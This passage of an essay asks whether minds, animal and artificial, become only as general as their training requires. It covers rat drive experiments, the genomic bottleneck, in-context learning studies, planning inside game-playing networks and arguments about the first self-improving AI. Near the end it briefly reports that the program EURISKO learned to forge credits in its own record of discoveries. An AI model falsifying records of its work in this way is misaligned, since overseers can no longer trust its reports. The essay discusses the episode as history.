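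Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers saying the experiment had too many treatments and others too few. His team repeated it with food pellets that differed in size or flavour. In *Cues*, Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968) reported that illness made rats avoid pellets by flavour but not by size, while shock had the opposite effect. The original result therefore didn't depend on something peculiar about flashing lights.

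*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a history of the research, points out that the original experiment lacked important controls, which later experiments added. In this kind of experiment, illness could make rats wary of every taste, even if they hadn't connected the illness with anything they drank. Researchers can check for this by making other rats ill at times unrelated to drinking.

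The effect is an example of prepared learning, the kind of bias that also evolved in Dunlap-Lehtilä's fruit flies. It narrows the possible causes a sick animal has to consider, but it also makes some real connections harder to learn. A rat would be slow to learn that a light predicts illness, even in a laboratory where it always does.

General reasoning can sometimes correct such a bias. If the traveller drinks from the well and then falls ill with malaria, the taste of the water may disgust her. Once a doctor explains that a mosquito infected her, she can go back to the well with a mosquito net. The disgust may remain, because learning the cause doesn't necessarily change the inherited reaction.

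### When a repulsive cue becomes attractive

Drives can also change how much an animal values something it already knows about. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes how water becomes more rewarding to a thirsty animal, and how even seawater can taste good to one that lacks salt. The traveller may have walked past the well many times without interest, but now that she is thirsty, the thought of it attracts her.

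In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested an extreme version of this in 12 rats. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube delivered a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

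The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt, a state these animals had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared. They sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase, and they still paid almost no attention to the third lever.

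The rats tasted the salty solution again only after this. They responded with licking movements that indicate pleasure, about 40 times as often as on any previous day. Several days later, when their salt levels had returned to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the 9% solution in the meantime.

If the rats had remembered only that the lever was bad, they should have avoided it until they discovered that salt now tasted good. They must also have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste, so that a new need could change how they responded to it.

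The researchers describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*:

V = (r + log κ) + γV′

V is how attractive a cue is now, r is the value learned from experience, and κ reflects the animal's current state. V′ is the value of what the animal expects next, and γ reduces the weight of later events. Suppose r is −2 and the animal expects nothing further, so V′ is 0. If the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, κ is 1 and its natural logarithm is 0, so V is −2. If a lack of salt raises κ to 20, the logarithm is about 3, and V becomes about +1.

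The formula shows how a bad cue can become a good one, but it doesn't explain how the brain selects which cues to boost. If κ applied to every cue, the third lever's value would rise from 0 to 3, and the rats should have rushed to it too. The boost must apply only to cues for salt, so the brain has to keep track of what each cue predicts.

This is good evidence that a drive can draw on a learned model of the world, but much weaker evidence of search, because a rat can approach a lever in front of it without planning. In some earlier experiments, when rats that had learned to perform an action for salt first needed it, they didn't work harder for it until they had tasted it again in that state. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the sudden change depends on a distinctive cue, such as the lever, for the drive to act on. The traveller's task is harder, because she is planning a route to a well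 she can't see.

In another report, elephants in Kenya ate salty rocks in a volcanic cave and later followed the smell of smoke back to the same mountain. This is closer to the traveller's detour, but the elephants still had a smell to follow.

How the brain produces the change is less certain. In 21 other rats, the salt cue combined with a need for salt raised a marker of neural activity in several regions, including one that contains dopamine neurons. But according to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region important for motivation, didn't change appetite for salt, though it did change water intake. Thirst and salt appetite may therefore depend on partly different mechanisms.

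### The genomic bottleneck

A genome is far too small to list every connection in a human brain. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and uses round numbers to argue for it.

- The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides. There are four kinds, so each can carry 2 bits, and the whole genome can carry about 6 billion bits.
- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total.
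- Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A list of all the connections would therefore take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The list would be about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, even if the genome contained nothing else. Zador rounds this up to at least six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million.

A very simple animal doesn't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection would need 91,204 bits (302²). Its genome can carry about 200 million bits (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*).

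A mammal's genome has to contain rules for growing connections. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can build a grid of any size. Zador thinks the bottleneck favours generic wiring and learning rules that work for many tasks. For example, the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, so both may use much of the same genetic information. A compact rule for learning from experience would take up much less of the genome than inherited knowledge of every landscape where a traveller might look for water.

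But a short rule can also build a rigid brain that never learns, so the size of the genome doesn't by itself show that a brain has to learn much. Shuvaev's team, which includes Zador, tested how much ability a small artificial genome could transmit. They trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits. The genome was a much smaller network, trained to calculate the strength of each connection from labels for the two artificial neurons being connected.

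This "genome" had 322 times fewer parameters than the full network, yet the network it produced identified 94% of new digits correctly before any training of its own. Full training from a random start gave about 98%, and guessing would give 10%. With 1,038-fold compression, the untrained network still got 79% right. Much specialised ability can therefore fit through a narrow bottleneck, although these compression ratios are far below 600,000 and recognising digits is much simpler than what a brain does.

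Compression didn't reliably make the networks more general. A network that had to recognise clothes learned slightly more slowly when Shuvaev and colleagues started it from the digit network's genome than when it started with random connections. In a larger network trained on colour photographs, the early layers process basic features of an image. Transferring only those layers helped a new network learn to read house numbers, but transferring the last layers made learning worse. A bottleneck may favour general features when the original task is rich enough to require them, but it can also preserve knowledge that is useful for only one task.

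Zador's wider argument partly supports the view that minds are only as general as their tasks require. Like the cost-benefit models of learning, it implies that selection favors instinct unless learning eventually leads to better performance. Zador concludes that selection restricts learning to what animals need for survival.

His two arguments support different conclusions. Selection may favour narrow learning, but every restriction on what an animal can learn must be encoded in the genome. A rule for learning whatever predicts reward could be shorter than one that also lists the domains in which to use it. Broad learning would then be a by-product of compactness. The strength of this effect is unclear because genome size can change. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, although even that would be about 15,000 times too small to list a human brain's connections.

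The bottleneck also favours drives that respond to simple signals, because it takes less information to specify a response to dehydration than a desire for every possible source of water. But Byrnes's argument about learned concepts is probably more important. Even a very large genome couldn't link thirst to the neurons that represent wells if those neurons differ from person to person. The circuits can still be elaborate. Swallowing, for example, requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles and keep food out of the airway.

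### Do drives limit generality or make it usable?

A planner with no goals has no basis for choosing one plan over another. Byrnes says that if MuZero, a program that learns to play games and plans its moves, always received zero reward, it would go on making random moves and never develop a purpose of its own. Learning also requires goals. Cosmides and Tooby argued that a forager needs inherited standards of success to recognise her mistakes. Drives can provide these standards without dictating how she solves a problem.

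Some drives may be necessary for a mind to become general. An adult can look for information because she has learned that it is useful, but a newborn hasn't learned this yet. Byrnes therefore thinks that a general learner needs inborn curiosity, at least early on. Curiosity alone might not be enough, since a child could spend years studying the shapes of clouds. An inherited drive to attend to faces and speech is narrow, but it could give the child much broader abilities by directing her to people, who can teach her most of what her society knows.

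Drives limit which goals people are likely to pursue. The traveller could plan a route past as many blue pebbles as possible, but she probably wouldn't follow it for a week unless it satisfied her curiosity, earned her money or impressed someone. Her drives limit how she uses her ability to plan more than they limit the ability itself. Over a lifetime, though, they also affect what she can do, because people get good at what they care enough to practise.

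Byrnes goes further and claims that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from inherited drives. He points out that cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus control parenting and other social behaviour, as well as aggression. That makes inherited social drives plausible. But the word "indirectly" makes the full claim hard to test, since someone can usually find a drive that might have led to a given desire. MuZero's need for a reward doesn't show that every human value has an inherited source.

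Sometimes a drive overrides a plan completely, because an inborn reaction can act before planning has any effect. The traveller may know that a ledge is wide enough to cross and still freeze when she looks down. Such reactions make evolutionary sense where one mistake could kill, since animals that had to learn the danger from experience would leave few descendants.

A drive can also change what a person wants without changing what she knows. A castaway may drink seawater even though she knows it will make her thirst worse. The chimpanzees that kept pointing to the larger pile of food had a similar problem, which disappeared when numerals replaced the food. Robinson and Berridge suggest that addiction may involve an extreme version of this, in which a cue makes someone want a drug even if they expect it to be unpleasant. Their rat experiment shows that a cue can suddenly become attractive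 even when every past experience of it was bad, though it can't show that human addiction works this way.

Drives can fail in a new environment too. Caribou use day length to time their migration, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. Climate change has altered temperatures but not day length, so the migration no longer matches the plants' growth, as Chen and Macosko describe. Humans have a similar problem with their drive to eat sugar, which was once scarce. General intelligence helped create this mismatch, because people used it to grow, refine and sell sugar in quantities their ancestors never encountered.

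People can also plan around their own drives. If the traveller knows she'll drink all her water in the first hour, she can give half of it to a companion and ask him to keep it until noon. She will still get thirsty before then, and may regret the arrangement, but she will have water left at noon.

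## Does training make a network only as general as its tasks require?

An artificial neural network doesn't eat, so the need for energy that may keep animal minds narrow doesn't limit it in the same way. How general it becomes depends on what its training rewards and penalises. Nearly all modern AI systems learn by some form of gradient descent, a method that reduces errors through many small adjustments.

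### How gradient descent selects among networks

A network turns inputs into outputs through a series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which start out random. After each batch of examples, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error.

Suppose a network predicts y by multiplying x by a single weight, w. If w is 1 and an example has x = 2 and y = 6, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so raising w would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. The prediction becomes 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Training a large model adjusts billions of weights at once in this way.

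Like natural selection, gradient descent depends on immediate improvements, so it is poor at building an ability whose parts are useless until all of them are in place. But the two processes differ in ways that affect generality.

- Spare capacity has no running cost, because a standard network of fixed size does the same amount of computation for each word or move however much it has learned.
- Gradient descent sets every weight directly, without a genomic bottleneck, so a network has room for a huge list of special cases.
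- Designers can add penalties of their own. A common one is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing errors.

Free capacity also lets a network memorise answers, which weakens the pressure to find a general method in the first place.

### Would training produce a search process?

Learned search is search that arises inside a trained network without anyone programming it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives the best-known argument for expecting it. A list of good moves for every chess position would be impossibly long, but a short search procedure can find them. Hubinger and colleagues argued that if training favours compact solutions, it should often favour search.

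Ivan Vendrov objects in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that a short program can take an enormous amount of computation to run. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order. With ten different items, that takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers like short programs because their time is much more expensive than computer time. But gradient descent works with a fixed amount of computation, and a network that uses it to compare possible actions has less left for good rules of thumb. Vendrov therefore expects training to produce something more like "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

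He makes an exception for problems with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. He also thinks humans are a poor guide to networks, because the genomic bottleneck made evolution favour compact solutions in a way that gradient descent doesn't.

Wentworth replied that planning by constraints avoids most of this computation, and that a general method for producing heuristics would take up less of a network than separate heuristics for each kind of problem. Vendrov found this persuasive enough to expect processes resembling A* in trained networks. But he thought Wentworth's argument from recursion applied mainly to networks that can repeat their own steps, which the transformers behind most language models couldn't do within a single pass.

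Part of this dispute is about the word "search", which Vendrov uses for evaluating many candidates and Wentworth uses for any general method of solving problems. Vendrov's point about budgets is also somewhat weaker now, because many newer language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This lets them use more computation on harder problems, even though the budget for each word is still fixed.

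Ruthenis adds an argument that doesn't depend on compactness. Agents in the real world often face situations they could not have memorised a response to, so if failure is fatal, selection directly favours the ability to work out what to do. Developers create a similar pressure when they avoid repeating training examples. The strength of that pressure depends on how unfamiliar the new examples are, since a new photograph of a cat, for example, doesn't require a new way of thinking.

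In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo breaks the problem into two questions: how much better a generally intelligent network would do than a narrow one in a given environment, and whether a series of small improvements leads to the general network. Even if a general network would make the fewest errors, training may get stuck on a narrow one that no small change improves.

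Ngo takes seriously the possibility that few environments provide such a path. As with chess, researchers expected Go and the video game StarCraft to require general intelligence, but the systems that learned to play them were specialized. He also doesn't think human evolution shows that the path is easy, because even if only one planet in a million had the right conditions, any beings able to wonder about it would live on one of those planets. Our ancestors may have needed an unusual combination of large groups, cooked meat, dexterous fingers and long childhoods.

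Byrnes answered that language was a problem for evolution because it is of little use to the first speaker, whom nobody else understands. AI developers don't have this problem, because a network can start with text that already contains human concepts. Ngo agreed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought, but he still doubted that predicting text would be enough to produce general reasoning.

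### How many tasks make a network general?

A direct test needs a known list of training tasks and a way to tell a narrow solution from a general one. Raventós, Paul and colleagues designed an experiment with both in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. To make an example, a computer drew eight random inputs, multiplied each by the matching hidden number, then summed the results and added noise to get the answer. A transformer saw up to 16 examples of a task and had to predict the answer to each one from those before it. Its weights didn't change during this process, so it had to learn the task from the examples, an ability called in-context learning.

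Two strategies could work:

- *Recall* compares the examples with every task from training and averages those tasks, giving more weight to the ones that fit better. No strategy does better on the training tasks.
- *Regression* estimates the hidden numbers from the examples, without using the list of training tasks. No strategy does better on new tasks drawn from the full range of possibilities.

Suppose each task multiplies x by one hidden number, which was 1 or 3 in training and is 5 in a new task. The examples are x = 1, y = 5 and x = 2, y = 10. Recall uses 3, the closest stored value, and predicts 12 for x = 4. The experiment's form of regression multiplies each x by its y, adds the products to get 25, and divides by the sum of the squared inputs plus the noise variance, 5 + 0.25. This gives an estimate of 4.76 and a prediction of about 19, close to the correct answer of 20.

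Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of tasks, up to about a million. With 64 or fewer tasks, a transformer behaved as if it were recalling the ones it had trained on, doing very well on those and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its behavior became more like regression.

When the number of training tasks was just below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768, training on more examples of the same tasks moved the network's behavior closer to recall. Above the threshold, the extra examples moved it closer to regression and improved its performance on tasks it had never seen.

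This is a problem for the training version of minimal generality, because the network learned a general method even though recall would have given a lower training error. But every task was a linear regression with the same kind of inputs. The network became general only within one domain, which is a much smaller step than hunters' descendants learning algebra.

Other results suggest that a modest sample of tasks can be enough. Doubling the length of the hidden list from 8 to 16 and then to 32 only roughly doubled the threshold each time, from about 16,000 tasks to about 65,000. The number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities closely would have grown exponentially.

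Weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Making a small transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, because the network could memorise more tasks. The resources needed for extra capacity are usually a reason to expect narrower minds in animals, but in this experiment weight decay favoured generality, because one method for all the tasks was simpler than a long list of answers.

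### Fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the training tasks and how complex it is. The paper repeats the regression experiment and adds two others. In one, a network saw balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next colour. It could do this either by recognising an urn from training or by counting the colours so far.

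Their formula can be written in simplified form as

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much better memorising fits the training tasks than the general method does. C is the penalty for the extra complexity of memorising. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence from training builds up. The network behaves mostly like the general method when η is below 0 and mostly like the memoriser when η is above 0.

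Early in training, N is small and the complexity penalty dominates. Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, ΔL is 0.1 and C is 50. The two sides balance when √N × 0.1 = 50, after 250,000 steps. If a longer list of tasks doubles the penalty to 100, they balance after 1,000,000 steps, four times as many. The general method lasts even longer if more tasks also make ΔL smaller.

The formula predicted the networks' outputs very well. In regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average, after the researchers fitted three constants to the data. It is less certain that complexity is the cause. Nobody can calculate the true complexity of a strategy, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by running ordinary compression software on code and data, then adjusted the size of the penalty to match the networks. They also tested only settings in which two strategies could explain nearly everything.

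The formula contradicts part of Raventós and colleagues' account. They found that networks above the threshold kept becoming more general as training continued, but Wurgaft and colleagues saw such networks drift slowly towards memorising. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the threshold partly marks where this drift becomes too slow to notice.

Mathematical work from October 2026 supports the idea that generality can be temporary. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, studied artificial documents whose words come from one of D topics. A network can learn the word frequencies of every topic, or it can use a simple rule that works for any topic:

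chance of a word = (times it has appeared + 1) / (words so far + size of vocabulary)

With a vocabulary of four words, a word that made up three of the first six has a predicted chance of 4/10 of coming next. One experiment used 32 words and 512 topics. To learn a rule of this form from data, the network has to estimate about 32² = 1,024 numbers, while storing the topics takes 512 × 31 = 15,872, so it learns the simple rule first. It specialises only once the words it has seen in training greatly outnumber the quantities it has to store.

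In that experiment, the network's errors on new topics fell and then rose as it trained on more documents. Cagnetta and Christensen argue that a powerful enough network must eventually specialise if it keeps training on a finite set of topics. So a network can be more general than its tasks require for part of its training and then lose that generality, though developers would not see the loss if they stopped training early enough.

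Diverse tasks can also speed up learning. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a mathematical model that first learns the structure tasks share and then learns their differences much faster. With enough diversity, the model could also handle tasks from regions that had zero probability in training, as long as all the tasks shared an underlying structure. Experiments with a GPT-2 transformer were consistent with these results.

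### From regression to game worlds

DeepMind tried task diversity on a much larger scale in 2021 with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. Its agents practised about 3.4 million tasks made from some 700,000 games, such as bringing objects together or hiding from an opponent. They could then play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they hadn't trained on. They often relied on a general but unsophisticated strategy of trying things until something worked.

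DeepMind's successor system, AdA, came out in 2023 and learned new problems within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. The company then moved to commercial video games with SIMA in 2024, which followed plain-language instructions such as "climb the ladder". An agent trained on several games did better than specialists each trained on one. SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, added the company's Gemini language model and could act in games that were new to it.

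These systems suggest that skills transfer between related worlds. They are weaker evidence about whether networks become more general than their training requires, because researchers trained each generation on more of the variety they wanted it to handle. Gemini had also learned from a large share of human writing, so SIMA 2's success doesn't show what practice in games can produce by itself.

### What a competent agent must know

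*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, any agent that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have an internal model of the world. An observer can work out the probability of each action's possible outcomes from how such an agent chooses its actions for different goals. For these agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model because an agent can keep consulting the world itself.

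Suppose an agent is in a warehouse where pulling a lever opens a gate 70% of the time. A researcher has it press one of two buttons before 20 pulls. If it presses red, it succeeds if the gate opens at most k times, and if it presses blue, it succeeds if the gate opens more than k times. A competent agent presses blue when k is 5 and red when k is 18. It should switch from blue to red when k reaches 14, which is 70% of 20, so the researcher can infer the odds from its choices even if it never states them.

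The theorem limits the error of this estimate:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability, and n is the largest number of subgoals in any goal the agent can handle. The agent's failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth. With goals a hundred times longer, it is within about 0.7 percentage points.

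The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the whole state at every moment and always make the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state. For agents that choose partly at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half.

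Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the world from the agents' choices.

An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Training an agent only on one-step rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn how its world works.

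The theorem helps explain how broad ability could come from ordinary tasks. The proof needs only a small set of either-or goals, but the knowledge those goals require would in principle be enough to plan for any other goal in the same environment. Similarly, the learner that needed a lot of machinery before it could learn anything could handle an eighth domain because it had already built that machinery for the first seven.

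But the theorem doesn't show that the agent can use this knowledge for new goals, or that it plans at all. The knowledge is also about one environment, so a perfect model of the warehouse would be little help in a courtroom. The theorem describes what an agent must know if it is good at long-term goals, but it doesn't explain why becoming good at so many of them was worth the energy for a primate. Richens and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that the result could remove the need to explain human abilities by social complexity or an unpredictable food supply.

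### Planning inside game-playing networks

A strong move doesn't reveal how a player found it. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, makes this point about transformers that reached grandmaster level in 2024 without any search program attached. These networks might recognise good moves from patterns on the board, or training might have produced some kind of look-ahead inside them. Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find out which.

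In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, with the program's separate search switched off. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker one didn't. Each solution depended on a sequence of at least three moves: the player's, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

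The network keeps separate information for each square of the board. The researchers made a small change to a position, such as removing a pawn, and copied the resulting activity for one square into the network while it was working on the original position. Around the tenth of the network's 15 layers, this did unusual damage when the square was the destination of the player's *next* move. On average, it would cut a 50% chance of choosing the right first move to 13%. Copying in the activity for the most important of the other squares would cut it only to about 37%.

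They also found a place where the network passed information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting just one number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, strongly reduced the network's chance of choosing the right move in more than 10% of the puzzles. A simple classifier could predict the player's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

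This is good evidence of look-ahead in some positions, but the puzzles were a very selective sample. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker in the rest. Looking ahead along one line of play is also a more limited ability than comparing several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the work to longer sequences and alternative moves. Leela's training may also have required look-ahead, since the network learned partly by imitating the results of a search program.

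Sokoban is a cleaner example because no search program supplied the answers. In this puzzle game, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned from rewards over 250 million moves, with no built-in model of the game.

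Simple classifiers could predict from the network's activity where it would later push each box. In one level, the network began planning a short route for a box, apparently detected that it was blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. It planned forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When Bush and colleagues altered the internal plan, the network's behaviour changed to match. During training, plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra thinking time.

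This result shows that gradient descent can produce search without anyone specifying it. It also fits Vendrov's exception, because Sokoban has few shortcuts and this network repeats its computation several times before each move. But nobody has shown that this network could plan for any goal other than putting boxes on targets, so it may fall well short of general-purpose search.

In language models, the evidence of planning is more mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's activity, and when they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The overview also discusses evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, plans within a line of text. When writing rhyming verse,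 the model seems to represent a possible rhyme before writing the words that lead up to it.

A model's written reasoning can also look like planning when it isn't. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model that learned noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. On one board, the model wrote an elaborate plan to force a win and chose a move that counted as optimal. But the plan had the opponent blocking in a square that was already full. The board also had four crosses and three noughts, so it should have been noughts' turn. Noughts were certain to lose whichever of the two empty squares they took, so any legal move would have been optimal.

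### Does practice in mathematics help with anything else?

Developers now train language models heavily on mathematics and programming, partly because a computer can check the answers. If that training also makes the models better at law, medicine or planning, it produces more generality than its rewards require. This would matter a great deal for AI systems that do AI research, because that research takes more than writing code.

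In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics didn't carry the gains over to other domains. When they trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, the results depended on the training method. Copies trained with reinforcement learning did well across domains, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities.

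How much a model gains from practising other domains also depends on the domain being tested. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six domains. Models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science when they practised other domains. They improved much less at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables unless they practised those directly. The researchers point out that models see a lot of mathematics, code and science in their earlier training on text. Practice in one domain may therefore help a model use what it already knows about another, without teaching it anything new.

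Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when they had only a few attempts, but the original models solved more when they had enough attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. Training that raises the 5% to 50% therefore makes the model far more useful without enabling it to solve a problem it could never solve before.

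This isn't true of all reinforcement learning. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for longer and on more varied problems, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. Long and varied practice seems more likely to create new skills, which is broadly what we would expect from the regression experiments. But the new skills were mostly in the kinds of reasoning that the model had practised.

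### One factor across many benchmarks

Language models' scores in different subjects, such as law and chemistry, correlate strongly, which would be unlikely if the models were collections of unrelated skills. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 language models on 12 tests and found a general factor similar to g, along with a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing. Models with more weights tended to score higher on both factors.

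The correlation with size suggests an explanation that doesn't require a general mental process. A company that can afford a larger network can usually afford more data about law, chemistry and everything else. The scores would then rise together even if each subject had its own mechanism, just as a parasite could create a g factor in mice with five independent modules. Many models in such samples are modified copies of the same few originals, so 591 models provide much less independent evidence than 591 people.

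Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). One factor accounted for much of the difference between models' scores on a wide range of benchmarks. A second, smaller factor distinguished models that were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at mathematics and vision, as Anthropic's Claude models typically are. Epoch AI raises the possibility that the main factor exists because developers work on every benchmark at once, rather than because skills carry over from one to another.

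The smaller factor shows that models are also uneven. A defender of minimal generality would expect this, because companies choose different training data and reward different skills, and a model should be best at tasks that resemble its training.

But a model with a general reasoning process would be uneven too. It would still need knowledge and practice in each domain. It might also reason well about a diagram but get the wrong answer because it misread the labels. People have broad minds and very uneven skills for similar reasons, as the chess master's memory for real positions shows.

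More scores are unlikely to decide between these explanations. Raventós and colleagues could tell recall from regression because they had chosen every task, but nobody has a comparable list of tasks for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

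## Would the first self-improving AI be only as general as its training required?

A self-improving AI can do the research and engineering needed to produce a more capable successor. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at all intellectual work, could design even better machines and so start an "intelligence explosion". But designing AI is only one kind of intellectual work. A system might do it well and still be poor at law, medicine or persuasion, so the first self-improving AI could be much less general than the machine Good imagined.

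### From seed AI to research agents

Programs could alter themselves long before they could do research. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1981, made discoveries using rules of thumb that it could also rewrite. It learned to forge credits in its list of who had discovered what, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improvement research. EURISKO could change its own rules without understanding what the changes were for.

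Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for an AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he argued that such a system would need some general intelligence before self-improvement helped it much. Without that, it would remain "nothing more than an optimizing compiler", a tool that makes programs run faster but doesn't change their design.

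The general intelligence could be crude, though. He expected developers to begin with a complete but very weak mind and build it up. He also thought this AI might surpass people at programming early on, because human brains didn't evolve for code. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter placing one pixel at a time. An AI that could perceive code in something like the way we see pictures could do better, even if it was far below human level at other tasks.

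Developers took a different route from the one Yudkowsky planned. He contrasted his plan with human evolution, which built many complex, specialised systems before it reached general intelligence. Language models look more like the evolutionary case, because they first acquired an enormous stock of particular knowledge and skills. Today's research agents are language models that can also use tools, write and run code, and do experiments over many hours.

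### The argument for a minimal start

The case for expecting the first self-improving AI to be minimally general has three steps.

1. Many designs could do AI research well enough to produce a better successor, and some of them are less general than others.
2. Developers will reach the least demanding of these designs first.
3. The first one to succeed will therefore be barely good enough, and no more general than AI research requires.

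This is the argument that humans are just past the threshold for civilisation, applied to machines.

Evolution supports the claim that many designs would suffice. Although it has no intelligence, it produced better and better minds, so Yudkowsky concedes that self-improvement might not strictly need general thought. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and the range of designs that would work within a few years may be much smaller. If generality is all or nothing, as Ruthenis thinks, every design that can do original research is equally general, and these designs can differ only in power.

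The claim about which design comes first is weaker, because "least demanding" can mean either the least general or the easiest to build. Among animals these tend to go together, since spare mental capacity uses food, but for AI developers the more general system may well be easier to build. To train a system on AI research alone, someone has to create a huge number of research problems and a way to mark the answers, whereas a company training a broad language model can start with text that people have already written about almost everything.

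There may be no single ranking of designs by how demanding they are. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against treating intelligence as one scale, because AI systems are likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman performance in others. For example, one system might choose experiments poorly but be fast enough to run thousands of them, while another might run only ten but choose them well, and neither design is plainly less demanding than the other.

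Whether the first success would be *barely* good enough depends on how much ability rises from one system to the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If the threshold for self-improvement is a score on that index and each new model gains only one point, the first model past the threshold will be less than a point above it.

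But developers might take a while to notice. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model released in February 2025, at most 19 months earlier. At that pace, a six-month delay would add at least five points. The 300,000-year delay between modern human brains and farming might not have added much, because brains were growing so slowly.

Even if the argument succeeds in showing that the first self-improving AI would have a low level of ability at AI research, it implies little about how broad the AI's abilities would be. A model could be only just good enough to improve its successor and still be able to translate poetry, explain tax law and plan a wedding.

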